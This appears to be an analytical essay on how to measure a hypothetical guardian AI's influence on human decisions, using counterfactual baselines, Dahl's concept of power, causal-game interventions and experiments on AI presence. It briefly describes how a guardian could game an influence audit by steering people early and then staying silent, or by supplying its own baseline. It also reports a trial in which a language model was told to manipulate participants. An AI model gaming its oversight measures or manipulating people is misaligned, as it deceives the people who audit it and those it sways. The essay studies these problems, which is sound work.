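# Measuring an AI's influence on human decisions when the AI is always present

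## Why influence has to be measured against something

A guardian AI is a very capable AI whose job is to prevent certain catastrophes and otherwise leave human affairs alone. Nobody has built one, but people have been describing them for twenty-five years. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) described a "Sysop" that would run beneath civilisation like a computer's operating system and step in when somebody tried to abuse another mind or aim a laser at a neighbour's house. It would remain present even on an Earth whose inhabitants had rejected advanced technology, "utterly unobtrusive, one hopes, but still there". In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, Goertzel (2011) proposed a mildly superhuman system with worldwide surveillance and a large force of robots, which would hold back dangerous technology and hand over control within 200 years. In *A night-watchman ASI as a first step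 toward a great future*, Neyman (2025) proposed a superintelligence (a system well beyond human ability) that would stop invasions, large-scale bioterrorism and the building of rival superintelligences, but leave ordinary murders to the police.

The three designs differ a good deal in scope. Goertzel's system, unlike Neyman's, would also work to abolish disease and scarcity. But each comes with some promise of restraint, which can be written as a non-interference clause stating that the guardian must not influence human decisions outside its charge. Without such a clause, a system strong enough to disarm any army on Earth would be hard to tell from a ruler. What the clause forbids depends heavily on how "influence" is defined.

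The word "influence" is hard to apply. In one of Neyman's examples, the night watchman sees Russia preparing to invade Poland and tells the Russian government that the invasion will fail. Neyman thinks it would then be rational for Russia to back off. If it does, the watchman has changed a human decision, as its job allows. Suppose the Russian government also bargains differently with Poland over trade because invasion is no longer an option. The watchman never mentioned trade. To apply the clause, we have to decide whether the watchman influenced the trade talks, and we can't tell from its words and actions alone.

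People's impressions do not show whether an AI has influenced their decisions. Conn (2017), in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, summarises a scenario by the physicist Max Tegmark in which a "protector god" intervenes only in ways that preserve people's feeling of control, and hides so well that many doubt it exists. People in that scenario would sincerely report no interference. Yudkowsky, in *What I Think, If Not Why*, hoped for a superintelligence that would set up better rules and then fade into the background, "silent as the laws of Nature once were". But people constantly plan around the laws of nature, so a silent guardian could still influence what they decide. Finding out whether it has influenced a decision requires comparing that decision with what would have happened otherwise.

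### Counterfactuals, policies and baselines

A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened under different conditions, such as "If the watchman had kept quiet, the army would have crossed the border." Nobody observes the army crossing, so the claim has to rest on a model of what depends on what. The usual way to use such a model is to imagine an intervention that sets a single variable to a chosen value and lets everything else change according to the model. This is different from looking for places where the variable happened to have that value. Cities that seldom consult an AI may differ in many other ways from cities that consult one daily, so comparing the two doesn't show what would happen if the second kind of city lost its AI.

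When the model contains people, the timing of the intervention also matters. People act on policies, which are complete rules for what to do in every situation, including situations that never arise. A guardian's policy, for example, covers what to do about a bioweapon even if nobody ever makes one. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) separates interventions that come before people choose their policies from those that come after. People know about the earlier kind and can adapt their policies to it, but they have already chosen their policies when the later kind occurs. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) builds on this by proving that any causal intervention in such a model can be broken down into a set of primitive ones. "Take the AI away" therefore stands for a specific list of changes, and different lists fit the phrase equally well.

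The alternative course of events that one settles on is the baseline. With a baseline in hand, influence has a general formula:

influence = d( P(decision | actual policy), P(decision | baseline) )

Here P(decision | actual policy) is the probability of each possible decision given the AI's actual policy, P(decision | baseline) is the probability of each given the alternative, and d is a distance between the two sets of probabilities. A common choice for d is half the sum of the absolute differences. For a yes-or-no decision, that is the gap between the two probabilities of a yes.

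Suppose a person accepts a proposal with probability 0.7 when the guardian is present. If nobody had ever built a guardian, she would have made her plans without one and accepted with probability 0.5, so the guardian's influence against that baseline is 0.2. A different baseline is that somebody secretly switches the guardian off the night before she decides. Because she doesn't know, her plans stay the same and she still accepts with probability 0.7, so the influence is zero. Both figures are correct, and which one applies depends on the answer to a question that Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) put as "relative to what?" in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*.

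A result from machine learning suggests that better data would not bring the two figures together. Methods for scoring how much each training example influences a model's behaviour produce conflicting rankings, which researchers commonly attribute to approximation error. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used an image classifier simple enough that they could compute the influences accurately, and varied one part of the counterfactual at a time. Removing an example led to different rankings from giving it extra weight. Rankings based on a single further step of training had almost no correlation with rankings based on letting the model reach a new optimum. However, two of their four measures of the model's behaviour gave identical rankings, because one always rises with the other. Two baselines may therefore agree in a given case, but researchers have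 to show that they do.

### What a zero means

The zero in the example depends on a convention about what counts as influence. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) uses a similar convention for language models. The experimenters remove one piece of information from the input, sample the model's answer four more times, and count the information as having no influence if it only reinforced an answer the model would have given anyway. This seems sensible for a guardian too, because advice that matches what a person was already going to do doesn't change what she does, however closely she listened.

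However, equal probabilities do not guarantee that each decision would have been the same. If a person accepts 70% of proposals both with and without the guardian, she may accept the same proposals in both cases. But her answer could also differ in as many as 60% of cases, half changing from acceptance to rejection and half the other way. The distance between the two distributions gives only the minimum share of cases in which the decision differed.

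Lehner and Yeo (2025), in *When is using AI the rational choice?*, use a stricter notion that applies to each case separately. They count an AI as having caused a decision if the decision would have been different had the person not used the AI in that instance. Their running example is a clinician who reads scans for cancer with an AI's help. In their illustrative numbers, the AI changes 9.5% of all readings from negative to positive and 10% from positive to negative, so it causes nearly one decision in five. But the clinician reports cancer in 32% of cases with the AI and 32.5% without it, so the influence measured across all patients is only 0.005.

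Comparing like with like, scan by scan or person by person, closes some of that gap, and an auditor of a guardian should do it. The rest is harder to close because a decision made only once has no frequency to count. Its probabilities have to come from a model of the person, and the case-by-case verdict requires more of that model than the formula does.

### What Dahl left open

All these definitions descend from one by the political scientist Dahl (1957). *The Concept of Power* describes a man on a street corner who "commands" drivers to keep to the right. They do, but nobody thinks he has any power over them, because they would have done so anyway. A policeman who turns the traffic off its usual route does have power over the drivers. Dahl concluded that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do "something that B would not otherwise do", and he used "power" and "influence"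 interchangeably for this purpose.

Dahl also defined the amount of A's power over B as M = p1 − p2, where p1 is the probability that B responds in a certain way if A performs some act, and p2 is the probability if A does not. If the Senate will raise taxes with probability 0.4 after a televised appeal by the President and 0.1 without one, M is 0.3. Dahl's student Jones has a 1 in 100 chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. A polite request doesn't change that chance, so its M is 0. A threat to fail him raises the chance to 99 in 100, so its M is 0.98. Unlike a distance, M can be negative. A father has negative power if asking his son to mow the lawn makes the son less likely to mow it, because he reliably goes swimming instead. M does not depend on what A intends.

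Dahl said little about "otherwise". In his formula it always means that A exists but does not perform the act. A professor who makes no threat is still Jones's professor and still has the right to fail him. Dahl called such resources the base of power and regarded the base as inert until somebody exploits it. But a nervous student might read the book unprompted because he knows what the professor could do. The formula would then count his reading in p2, among the things he would have done anyway. The influence missed this way is small for professors, but it could be most of the effect for a guardian, which has an enormous base and seldom acts.

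*Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power* (Riker, 1964) compares Dahl's definition with one that treats influence as the ability to restrict the range of outcomes. By that second definition, a guardian that rules out nuclear war has influence even if everyone makes the same decisions as before. Dahl's definition fits the non-interference clause better because the clause is about decisions, but using it requires specifying what people would otherwise have decided.

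Trials of today's AI tools also need a baseline. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues, 2026) treats an AI diagnostic aid as an intervention and compares it with a control group of physicians who have no AI. To carry results over from one model to the next, it adds an optional assumption that when the AI gives a neutral output, such as deferring to the radiologist, the physician behaves as if there were no AI. If that holds, an AI that does nothing gives the same baseline as an absent AI. Zhang and colleagues point out that a trial could refute the assumption by finding that, among patients for whom two models both gave the neutral output, those with the same true diagnosis fared differently under one model than under the other. The assumption is a reasonable guess about a radiologist with one more tool. But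 if everyone on Earth knows about an AI guardian, no one is left to form a control group, and I would not extend the assumption to that case.

### Whether, how much, and whether it was wrong

Arguments about AI influence often confuse several questions, including whether there was any influence and how much. There was influence if the distance is above zero, and the size of the distance is the amount, though amounts are harder to compare than the formula suggests. Dahl could get ten students to turn up for a Friday examination, while the New Haven police could keep about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying the parking limit. He thought no one could say who had more power without deciding arbitrarily how to weigh the kind of response, the number of people and the change in probability. The same difficulty arises in comparing a guardian that nudges a billion people's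 choice of breakfast with one that tips a single president's choice about a war.

The size of an influence doesn't show whether it was wrong. Carroll and colleagues point out that influence is the main thing people want from a tutoring program or a therapy chatbot. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) adopts a definition of harm on which an AI's decision harms a person if she would have been better off had the AI made some default decision instead. This definition also needs a baseline, but it compares how well her life goes rather than what she chooses. The watchman's warning to Russia scores high on influence, yet it may well leave the Russians better off.

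This distinction affects how the clause should be drafted. Goertzel's design includes a strong inhibition against actions whose results most people would oppose "if they knew about the action in advance". This test uses its own counterfactual to judge whether an action is wrong, and it would let the system steer people to any degree as long as most of them would have approved. A clause against influence as such is stricter, and it doesn't require the guardian to judge which influence is legitimate. One commenter on Neyman's proposal doubted that a night watchman could make that judgment reliably even for propaganda.

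### What a good baseline should do

A baseline for the non-interference clause should count the guardian's presence as influence when it changes people's decisions. People may decide differently because they know the guardian is there. A comparison will miss this effect if they believe the guardian is there in both cases, as they did with the secret switch-off.

The measure should also not count everything. A guardian that prevents a pandemic changes who lives, who marries whom and who runs for office, and so affects nearly every later decision in the world. If all of that is forbidden influence, the guardian breaks the clause by doing its job, and the clause can't guide its other choices. This requirement is hard to reconcile with the previous one, because the simplest way to capture the effect of the guardian's presence is to compare the world with one where the guardian is absent, and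 that comparison also counts everything its good works changed.

Someone also has to be able to work out the baseline. Asking people what they would have done is a poor method. Lehner and Yeo expect experts to overrate their unaided judgement and, after an AI's error, to believe wrongly that they would not have made it. Records of behaviour can also mislead. When Dahl and two colleagues ranked 34 US senators by influence, they had no record of what each senator had done before a vote, so they had to use the vote itself. A senator who merely guessed the majority's view and voted with it would have ranked at the top, which Dahl called the problem of the chameleon.

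A baseline should also be hard for a guardian AI to game. If the comparison starts on the day of the decision, a guardian that steered the person the month before and then kept quiet would score zero. If only the guardian can predict what people would have done without it, it would supply the figure used to decide whether it has broken its own rule.

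## How an AI that does nothing can still change decisions

Someone deciding whether to run a risky experiment will consider what happens if it goes wrong. If she expects the guardian to step in, the guardian has already affected her decision, even though it hasn't acted and may never need to. This is an existence effect, a change in people's decisions caused by knowing that the AI is there, whether or not it acts. Existence effects can make people bolder or more cautious, and can change which skills they maintain. These effects may not appear in a record of the guardian's actions.

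### The rule of anticipated reactions

Political scientists knew this difficulty by the 1930s. Sir Eyre Crowe, a senior official at the British Foreign Office, was once asked how much public opinion influenced foreign policy, and he said he knew of only one case, a dispute over Venezuela, in which the public had forced the office to change its policy. But officials there discussed almost daily how the public and Parliament would react to possible moves. They seldom had to reverse a decision because they had usually predicted the reaction and avoided provoking it.

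In 1937 the political scientist Carl Friedrich called this the rule of anticipated reactions. According to the rule, if a group has once forced a government to back down, it has probably influenced many other decisions that nobody had to reverse. By the same reasoning, one blocked attempt to build a bioweapon would suggest that other people had quietly dropped similar plans.

That inference needs at least one reversal, and reversals happen when somebody misjudges how the guardian will react. People who understand the guardian perfectly will never attempt anything it would block. Its log therefore records fewer interventions as people learn to predict it, even if it affects more of their decisions. An auditor who reads only the log can't tell a guardian that deters everyone from one that nobody takes into account.

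Dahl's definition of power has the same gap. In *Some questions about the concept of power*, Nagel (1968) objected to its requirements that the powerful party take some positive action and have a demonstrable connection to the person influenced. Together, these requirements exclude influence through anticipated reactions and through the manipulation of information. Nagel proposed to include both by modifying Harsanyi's extension of the definition. In 1975 he offered a definition that doesn't require an action, in which influence is a causal relation between an actor's preferences about an outcome and the outcome itself.

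Under the 1975 definition, we test whether a guardian has influence by imagining that it had different preferences and asking whether people would decide differently. By this test, the night watchman influences the trade talks between Russia and Poland, because Russia would presumably bargain harder if the watchman had no objection to invasions. The test is hard to apply to preferences because nobody can inspect them directly. Applying it to the guardian's policy is easier, because people try to predict that policy when they make plans.

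### Rescue and deterrence

In the rescue case, a laboratory director is considering an experiment that would gain her 8 units of whatever she values but has a 10% chance of causing an accident that would lose her 100. Declining is worth 0. Without a guardian, the expected value of going ahead is 8 − 0.1 × 100 = −2, so she declines. If a guardian would avert any accident, the expected value is 8, so she proceeds.

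In 90% of runs, no accident begins and the guardian never acts. In the other 10%, it acts only after the director has made her decision, so the act can't be what changed it. Across a thousand laboratories like hers, the log would contain about a hundred rescues, but the guardian would have changed all thousand decisions.

If the director thinks the guardian would avert an accident with probability q, the expected value of proceeding is 8 − 0.1 × 100 × (1 − q), or 10q − 2. This is positive whenever q is above 0.2, so she might go ahead because of the guardian even if she thinks it will probably fail. Since q is a belief, a guardian that didn't exist would have the same effect if she believed in it. If she fully trusted a real guardian that works only one time in ten, she would proceed with an experiment whose true expected value was −1.

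The director also has some influence over the guardian. By going ahead, she risks an accident that it would have to prevent. Nagel stressed that weaker parties influence stronger ones too, and a guardian with a firm duty to rescue can be influenced this way because its workload depends on how many people decide to rely on it.

A guardian can also deter a team from attempting a project. Suppose the project is worth 5 if it succeeds and costs 1 to attempt. Without a guardian, the team attempts it and ends up with 4. If a guardian would block the project, an attempt would leave the team with −1, so the team doesn't try. The guardian then has nothing to block, so it doesn't act in any run.

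If the team expects a block with probability b, the attempt is worth 5 × (1 − b) − 1, which is negative only when b is above 0.8. Deterring this team takes much more certainty than emboldening the director did, but that is because of the numbers in this example. If we subtracted 4 for the attempt instead of 1, any b above 0.2 would deter the team.

Mistaken beliefs about the guardian last longer in the deterrence case. A director who trusts an unreliable guardian will eventually have an accident, and other directors will hear about it. But a team that wrongly expects the guardian to block a harmless project never tries it, so it never finds out that the guardian would have allowed it. The same is true of any other team with that belief, so a guardian could keep people out of a whole field that the guardian's builders never meant it to restrict.

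### Availability, observation and silence

In the adviser case, a city employs engineers to inspect its bridges and check contractors' designs. A guardian then becomes available that will also answer any engineering question for free. When two of the engineers retire, the council doesn't replace them, because it can ask the guardian in an emergency. A few years later, the council closes the department. Nothing serious has gone wrong by then, so nobody has asked the guardian anything, but its availability has changed how the city is run.

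Closing the department affects later decisions too. A council without engineers has trouble judging whether an unusual bridge design is sound, so it may stick to standard ones, or it may get more adventurous because help is always available. Some local students see that the city no longer hires engineers and study something else. The director could cancel tomorrow's experiment if she learned tonight that the guardian was gone, but the city would need years to rebuild its department.

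Watching people can change their decisions even if the watcher never responds. Any guardian that looks for hidden weapons programmes has to observe a lot of innocent activity. Suppose a chemist wants to order a reagent for harmless research worth 2 to her, but the reagent can also be used to make nerve agents. She thinks there is a 1% chance that the guardian will misread the order and shut her laboratory for a month, a loss of 300. Her expected loss is 3, so the order is worth 2 − 3 = −1 to her, and she picks another topic even though the guardian has taken no action.

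The chemist in that example fears a penalty, but other people may just dislike being overheard. A union committee might talk less freely in front of a guardian that isn't looking for union activity and can't punish anybody. Experiments have measured how much people change their behavior when they are observed. People hold back even more when they don't know what the guardian is looking for, because they avoid anything that might be forbidden.

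Silence can change decisions as well, because people draw conclusions from it. Suppose a town council is deciding whether to allow a chemical plant, and it puts the chance that the plant would cause a catastrophe at 5%. The council knows that the guardian would warn it of 95% of such catastrophes and never gives false alarms. If the guardian says nothing, then by Bayes' rule the chance of a catastrophe falls to 0.05 × 0.05 divided by (0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95), which is about 0.26%, or 1 in 380. The council may well then approve a plant it would otherwise have turned down.

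The council in this example reasoned correctly, but it could easily have mistaken the guardian's silence for general approval. The guardian warns only of catastrophes. It would have kept just as quiet about a plant that was going to bankrupt the town, so its silence is no evidence about the town's finances. The guardian can't avoid this problem by being more careful about when it stays quiet, because once people know it would warn them of some things, they can infer something from the absence of a warning. By choosing what to warn about, a guardian also affects what people conclude from its silence, which is close to the influence through information that Nagel found missing from Dahl's account.

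### Why deleting the guardian's acts is not enough

An obvious way to test for influence is to delete the guardian's actions from a model of the situation and see whether people decide differently. This test finds no influence in either the rescue case or the deterrence case. *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, the source of the distinction between changes that come before people choose their policies and changes that come after, also provides the tools needed to explain why.

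The paper's basic model, a causal game, is a diagram of chance events, decisions and payoffs, with arrows from each one to those it directly affects. In the rescue case, an arrow runs from the director's decision to the accident, another runs from the accident to the guardian's act, and all three have arrows to the director's payoff. No arrow runs from the guardian's act back to the director's decision, because the director decides first. Setting a variable in such a diagram can affect only what lies downstream of it, so changing the guardian's act can't change the director's decision, whatever numbers go into the model.

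*Reasoning about Causality in Games* solves this by adding a second layer of variables, which it calls mechanism variables. Each decision gets a variable for the rule behind it, and each chance event or payoff gets one for the probabilities that govern it. The guardian's rule might be "if an accident begins, stop it", and the director's might be "proceed". In this layer an arrow runs from the guardian's rule to the director's, because she takes into account what the guardian would do when she chooses her rule. The influence passes from the guardian's rule to hers and then to her decision, without going through the guardian's act, so it can exist even when the guardian does nothing.

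The second layer also requires an assumption about how people choose their rules, usually that each person's rule is the best response to everyone else's. A set of rules that meets this condition is a Nash equilibrium. For a pre-policy change, the analyst alters the game first and then works out what people would choose in the altered game. For a post-policy change, the analyst works out what people choose in the original game, keeps their rules fixed, and then makes the change. A purely post-policy change therefore leaves the set of equilibria as it was.

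A change is pre-policy if people know about it when they choose, regardless of when it happens. If everyone has read that the guardian will be off next March, the switch-off is a pre-policy change.

In the paper's job market example, a change can help or hurt workers depending on whether the employer knows about it before setting its hiring rule. Half of all workers are hard-working and half are lazy. A job is worth 5 to a worker, and university costs a hard-working student 1 and a lazy one 2. The employer's hiring system has no information about applicants except whether they have a degree. In one equilibrium, everybody goes to university, the system hires only graduates, and the average worker's payoff is 3.5. Suppose a lottery lets only half of them attend. If the hiring rule stays the same, those who lose the lottery get no job and the average payoff falls to 1.75. If the employer knows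 about the lottery before setting its rule, its best rule is to hire everyone, because a degree carries no information about who works hard, and the average payoff rises to 4.25.

The three guardian cases come out as follows.

| Case | With the guardian | Acts deleted without anyone knowing | Guardian removed before people choose, with everyone knowing | How often the guardian acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
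| Rescue | Director proceeds | Director proceeds | Director declines | 10% of runs |
| Deterrence | Team does not try | Team does not try | Team tries | Never |
| Adviser | City closes its department | City closes its department | City keeps its department | Only if the city asks |

In the rescue and deterrence cases, the post-policy test gives an influence of 0 and the pre-policy test gives 1, the maximum for a yes-or-no decision. In the adviser case, the removal has to be announced before the council starts letting engineers go. A later announcement would change what the council does next but wouldn't bring the department back.

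The post-policy test usefully measures what the guardian's acts are worth, given the plans people have already made. If someone secretly disables the guardian in the rescue case, the director still proceeds, and the expected value of her experiment falls from 8 to −2. The guardian's acts are therefore worth 10 to her. But if the guardian had never been there, she would have declined and ended up with 0, so having a guardian is worth only 8 to her. The difference of 2 is the expected loss she would have avoided by declining. In the deterrence case, the guardian does nothing, so its acts are worth nothing to the team, but its presence leaves the team 4 worse off.

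Two assumptions in these models need care when applied to a guardian. The first is that everyone knows the game's probabilities and payoffs. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* acknowledges that relaxing this assumption would add complications, which it leaves aside. Real people would have incomplete and often mistaken beliefs about a guardian, and the director's threshold of 0.2 shows how much can depend on those beliefs. The second assumption is that people choose their best response, though the framework also allows them to settle for a choice close to the best. A director who accepts any option within 2 units of the best might run the experiment even without a guardian, and then it is unclear whether the guardian changed her decision.

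### When only some people know

In practice, some people would usually know that the AI had been switched off and others would not. A few governments might notice within the hour, while most laboratories carried on as before for weeks. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* extends the framework to changes that only some people can see. Each person adapts only to the changes visible to them.

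The paper's four primitive interventions are fixing an ordinary variable (e.g. setting the guardian's act to "nothing"), fixing a mechanism variable (e.g. setting the guardian's rule to "never act"), adding an ordinary variable, and removing one (e.g. deleting the guardian from the diagram). For each change, the analyst must also specify who knows about it.

Suppose the director has an insurer that covers the full cost of any accident and charges a premium equal to the loss it expects. While the guardian is running, the insurer expects no loss and charges nothing, so the director proceeds with the experiment and gains 8. If somebody switches the guardian off and tells only the director, her insurance is still free, so she still proceeds if she cares only about her own costs. If only the insurer is told, it expects a loss of 0.1 × 100 = 10 and raises the premium to 10. The experiment would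 then leave the director with 8 − 10 = −2, so she declines, even though she doesn't know the guardian is off.

Here, the decision reverses only if someone other than the person making it is told that the guardian has been removed. An experimenter who wanted to remove a guardian without the director adapting would therefore have to keep the news from her insurer as well as from her, and probably from her lenders and suppliers. The more businesses plan around the guardian, the harder it would be to arrange a true post-policy change.

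### When there is more than one answer

Even a complete model with every belief specified may not give a single answer to what would have happened without the guardian. A game can have several Nash equilibria, and assuming that people respond well to each other doesn't determine which one they would reach. In the job market, for example, the average worker gets 5, 4 or 3.5, depending on the equilibrium. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* therefore defines the answer to a causal question as a set, with one member for each equilibrium.

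In the adviser case, suppose that two cities can keep their own engineers only by funding a training school together. If both pay, each gains 3. A city that pays alone loses 1, and a city that doesn't pay gets 0. With a guardian offering free advice, the school isn't worth having and neither city pays. Without the guardian, there are three equilibria. In one, both cities pay, because each does better by matching the other. In another, neither pays, because no city wants to pay alone. In the third, each pays with probability 0.25, which leaves the other indifferent. The guardian's influence on a city's decision to pay is therefore 1, 0 or 0.25, depending on which equilibrium the cities would be in without it.

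Neither city pays while the guardian is present, so observing them then doesn't show which equilibrium would have held without it. Records from before the guardian arrived might help, if the cities were already paying. Otherwise, the framework lets an analyst check whether a claim holds in every equilibrium, report the highest and lowest values, or assign probabilities to the equilibria and take an average. The average is a single number, but it depends on the probabilities chosen.

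Analysts can sometimes rule out an equilibrium. Suppose the guardian in the deterrence case dislikes using force so much that, once a project has started, it would rather let the project finish than block it. There is still a Nash equilibrium in which the guardian's rule is to block and the team stays away, because the guardian never has to carry out its rule. Subgame perfection, a stricter standard, requires each rule to remain the best choice in every self-contained part of the game, including parts that are never reached. The threat to block fails this test, so under that standard the team tries the project and the guardian lets it finish.

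A guardian can make its threat credible by committing to the rule in advance. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* treats fixing a policy before the game begins as a strategic advantage for an agent. If a guardian's builders fix its policy and publish it, people have less to guess about, and an auditor has fewer equilibria to consider. But publishing the policy also deters the team from trying, when it could otherwise have ignored the threat.

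## Experiments on the effects of presence and availability

To separate the effect of an AI's presence from the effect of its acts, an experimenter has to vary what people know independently of what the AI does. Let Y(k, a) be the average decision in a group, where k is 1 if its members know about the AI and 0 if they don't, and a is 1 if the AI acts and 0 if it doesn't. The existence effect is Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0), which compares people who know about an idle AI with people who don't. The effect of the AI's acts on people who know about it is Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0). The two add up to Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0), the effect of the whole policy.

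Measuring both parts takes at least three groups. With only two, the meaning of the result depends on what the experimenters told the comparison group.

### Notice of compulsory services

Some of the best evidence comes from outside AI research. In 1994, Kentucky began requiring many people on unemployment benefits to attend job-search workshops, counselling or similar services to keep their payments. The state scored claimants by how long it expected them to stay on benefits and filled places from the highest score down. When an office couldn't take everyone with the borderline score in a given week, a lottery chose among them. *Is the Threat of Reemployment Services More Effective than the Services Themselves?* (Black, Smith and colleagues, 2002) used these lotteries as an experiment. Over 21 months, they picked 1,236 people, who got a letter telling them about the requirement, and left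 745 exempt.

After two weeks of benefits, at about the time the letters arrived, around 13% of the letter group stopped claiming, compared with 4% of the exempt group. Claimants still had to attend an orientation session before they could start any service, so the services can't explain most of these exits. The gap between the groups in the share still claiming was already 8.3 percentage points and never rose above 11, so about three-quarters of the largest gap appeared almost as soon as people learned of the requirement.

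The letter group earned $1,054 more in the year after claiming, mainly because its members returned to work sooner. They also spent 2.2 fewer weeks on benefits, though that figure is probably somewhat too high. Their benefit payments fell by only $143, less than one week's average benefit, and Black and colleagues traced part of the mismatch to how the state recorded repeat claims.

Expecting a service can also keep people on benefits. Claimants who thought the workshops would bring better job offers had a reason to stay and wait for them. The early exits show only that more people wanted to avoid the services than wanted to receive them. Most of the services took just four to six hours, so Black and colleagues checked whether the effect faded as later claimants heard how little was involved, and found no such trend. Some people may have kept overestimating the burden because they left before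 finding out, but others probably had a job available and preferred not to attend.

No group in the trial received the letter but was then excused from the services, so the trial doesn't measure Y(1, 0) directly. Researchers must instead use timing to separate the letter's effect from that of the services. This works less well after the first few weeks, when an exit could be due to either the letter or a workshop. The trial isolates the effect of an announced policy before anyone carries it out. This is close to an existence effect, but it requires somebody to make the announcement, as the state did here by sending the letter.

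### Knowing that an AI will learn or judge

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts the split or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) had participants respond to proposed splits of $10. In their second experiment, they told 127 randomly selected people that their answers would train an AI they would face later, and 107 others that their answers would train an AI only other people would face. They told the 101 people in the control group nothing about training.

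Both training groups rejected more offers of $3 or less than the control group did, with no detectable difference between the two training groups. Whether an offer came from an AI or another person also made no detectable difference. People changed their decisions because their answers would be used to train an AI, even when they would never encounter that AI themselves.

The stakes were tiny, since rejecting an unfair offer cost at most 15 cents. The comparison is also flawed because the training groups saw a picture of a webcam and a reminder about training in every round, while the control group saw neither. Some people may have rejected low offers to train the AI, and others because they felt watched. Only the second reason would apply to a guardian that monitors people without learning from them.

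Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, extended this work to five experiments. They also invited participants back and told everyone that this time no AI would learn from their answers. The people who had trained an AI earlier kept behaving as they had before, which Treiman and colleagues attribute to habit. Measuring a guardian's influence by announcing that it was off and watching what people did next would have the same problem. Habits formed under the guardian would carry over into the baseline, so the measured influence would be too small.

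Job applicants also adapt to an AI they expect to judge them. Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025), in *AI assessment changes human behavior*, report 12 studies with 13,342 participants. In one, they randomly assigned people to describe how they approach tasks for an AI assessor, for a human assessor, or with no mention of assessment. People rated how analytical they were on a seven-point scale, averaging 5.85 for the AI, 5.60 for the human and 5.42 with no assessor.

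The effect of the AI is therefore 0.25 compared with a human assessor and 0.43 compared with no assessor. An employer replacing a recruiter with software would want the smaller figure. The larger one is more relevant to a guardian that watches places where nobody was watching before, because it includes the 0.18 effect of being assessed at all.

A modest shift in an average can change many individual outcomes. Goergen and colleagues calculated that if an employer accepted only people who scored above 6, 27% of participants would be accepted under AI assessment but not under human assessment. Some of that 27% is probably due to ordinary variation, since participants gave the two descriptions at least four days apart.

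These were mostly imagined applications, but the effect also appeared when something was at stake. In a later study, 2,321 people ranked eight attributes by how well each described them, and the best performers would join a research pool. People who expected an algorithm to assess them ranked analytical attributes higher than people who expected a human assessor. This difference disappeared when participants first had to write down why their expectations about the algorithm might be wrong. In another study, people who had to explain why an algorithm might focus on emotions and intuition presented themselves as less analytical than people assessed by a human.

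The experimenters changed only what people in these groups thought the algorithm valued. An experiment on a guardian's presence would likewise measure its effect given what people believed about the guardian at the time, and a better-informed public might react differently or even in the opposite direction. Having a human make the final decision wouldn't necessarily remove the effect either. When Goergen and colleagues told applicants that an AI would assess them first but a human would make the final decision, the applicants still presented themselves as more analytical than those assessed only by a human, though less so than those assessed only by an AI.

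The evidence from real hiring is weaker. In a pilot on the freelancing site Upwork, 278 applicants rated themselves 4.41 on average for a job with an AI assessor and 4.02 for an otherwise identical job with a human one. The site didn't allow the experimenters to guarantee random assignment, so people who applied to an AI-assessed job may have already differed from the other applicants.

### When people can ignore the help

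Trials of AI tutors come closer to the adviser case, because students decide whether and how much to use the tutor. Researchers randomly assign access, so comparing all students who had it with all who didn't, regardless of use, measures the effect of making help available. That includes any effect on students who never ask for help but prepare differently because they could.

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Randomly assigned students spent their daily remedial maths sessions on Khan Academy, an online learning site, with its AI tutor a click away. Assignment raised their maths scores by about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. Of these students, 96% tried the tutor at least once, but the median student messaged it on only a third of practice days and in 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a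 mistake.

The students received the practice site and the tutor together, so the trial doesn't isolate the effect of the tutor's availability. Oreopoulos and Low note that the gains resemble those from Khan Academy without AI, which suggests that having the tutor there added little. If its availability had made students careless about learning the material, the gains might have been smaller than usual.

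They also estimate that a full year of active participation would raise scores by 0.14 standard deviations. Researchers commonly get such a figure by dividing the effect of assignment by the rate of participation. If access raises the average by 0.07 and half the students participate, for example, the effect per participant is 0.14. This method is valid only if access has no effect on the students who don't participate. That is a reasonable assumption for most teaching software, but for a guardian it would rule out the existence effect and attribute changes among people who never used the guardian to those who did.

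*AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) describes a German trial that tested more directly whether help replaces effort. The trial randomly gave 334 university students, who were preparing for an exam with rewards for doing well, a textbook alone, a textbook with an AI tutor that they could use only after some independent reading, or a textbook with unrestricted access to the tutor. The paper reports that the tutor improved learning without reducing the effort students put into reading. This is some evidence that people don't always let their own abilities slide when help is available. But an exam gives students a strong reason to learn the material themselves, and the city in the adviser case had no comparable test.

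"Available" can describe a range of policies. Gallegos (2026), in *Guidance Over Adoption*, built an AI assistant for an econometrics course in Chile and ran two randomised interventions across seven sections of the course. In *Guiding College Students' AI use Improves Learning*, a J-PAL article about the trial, he stresses that adoption depends on more than access. Having officials encourage people to consult an adviser is therefore a different treatment from putting the same adviser on a website that nobody mentions.

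A sharper test of availability would measure behaviour before anyone could ask for help. Experimenters could tell some towns that an adviser would answer questions in next year's flood season, tell others that it would not, and compare how many pumps and engineers each group had by spring. Any difference would have to come from expecting the adviser's help, since it would not yet have answered any questions.

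### What persuasion trials measure

Trials of AI persuasion usually measure how an AI's words affect people who have to read them. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. About two-thirds of them discussed it for at least five exchanges with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one option. The model was told to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt, with half of these people, and not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation with the other half.

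The remaining third read a set of cards with arguments that the experimenters had chosen to favour one option. Participants in all three groups gave their views on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after. The experimenters counted how many had strengthened their view in the intended direction or crossed to the other side of 50. They also asked participants to commit themselves, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus payment.

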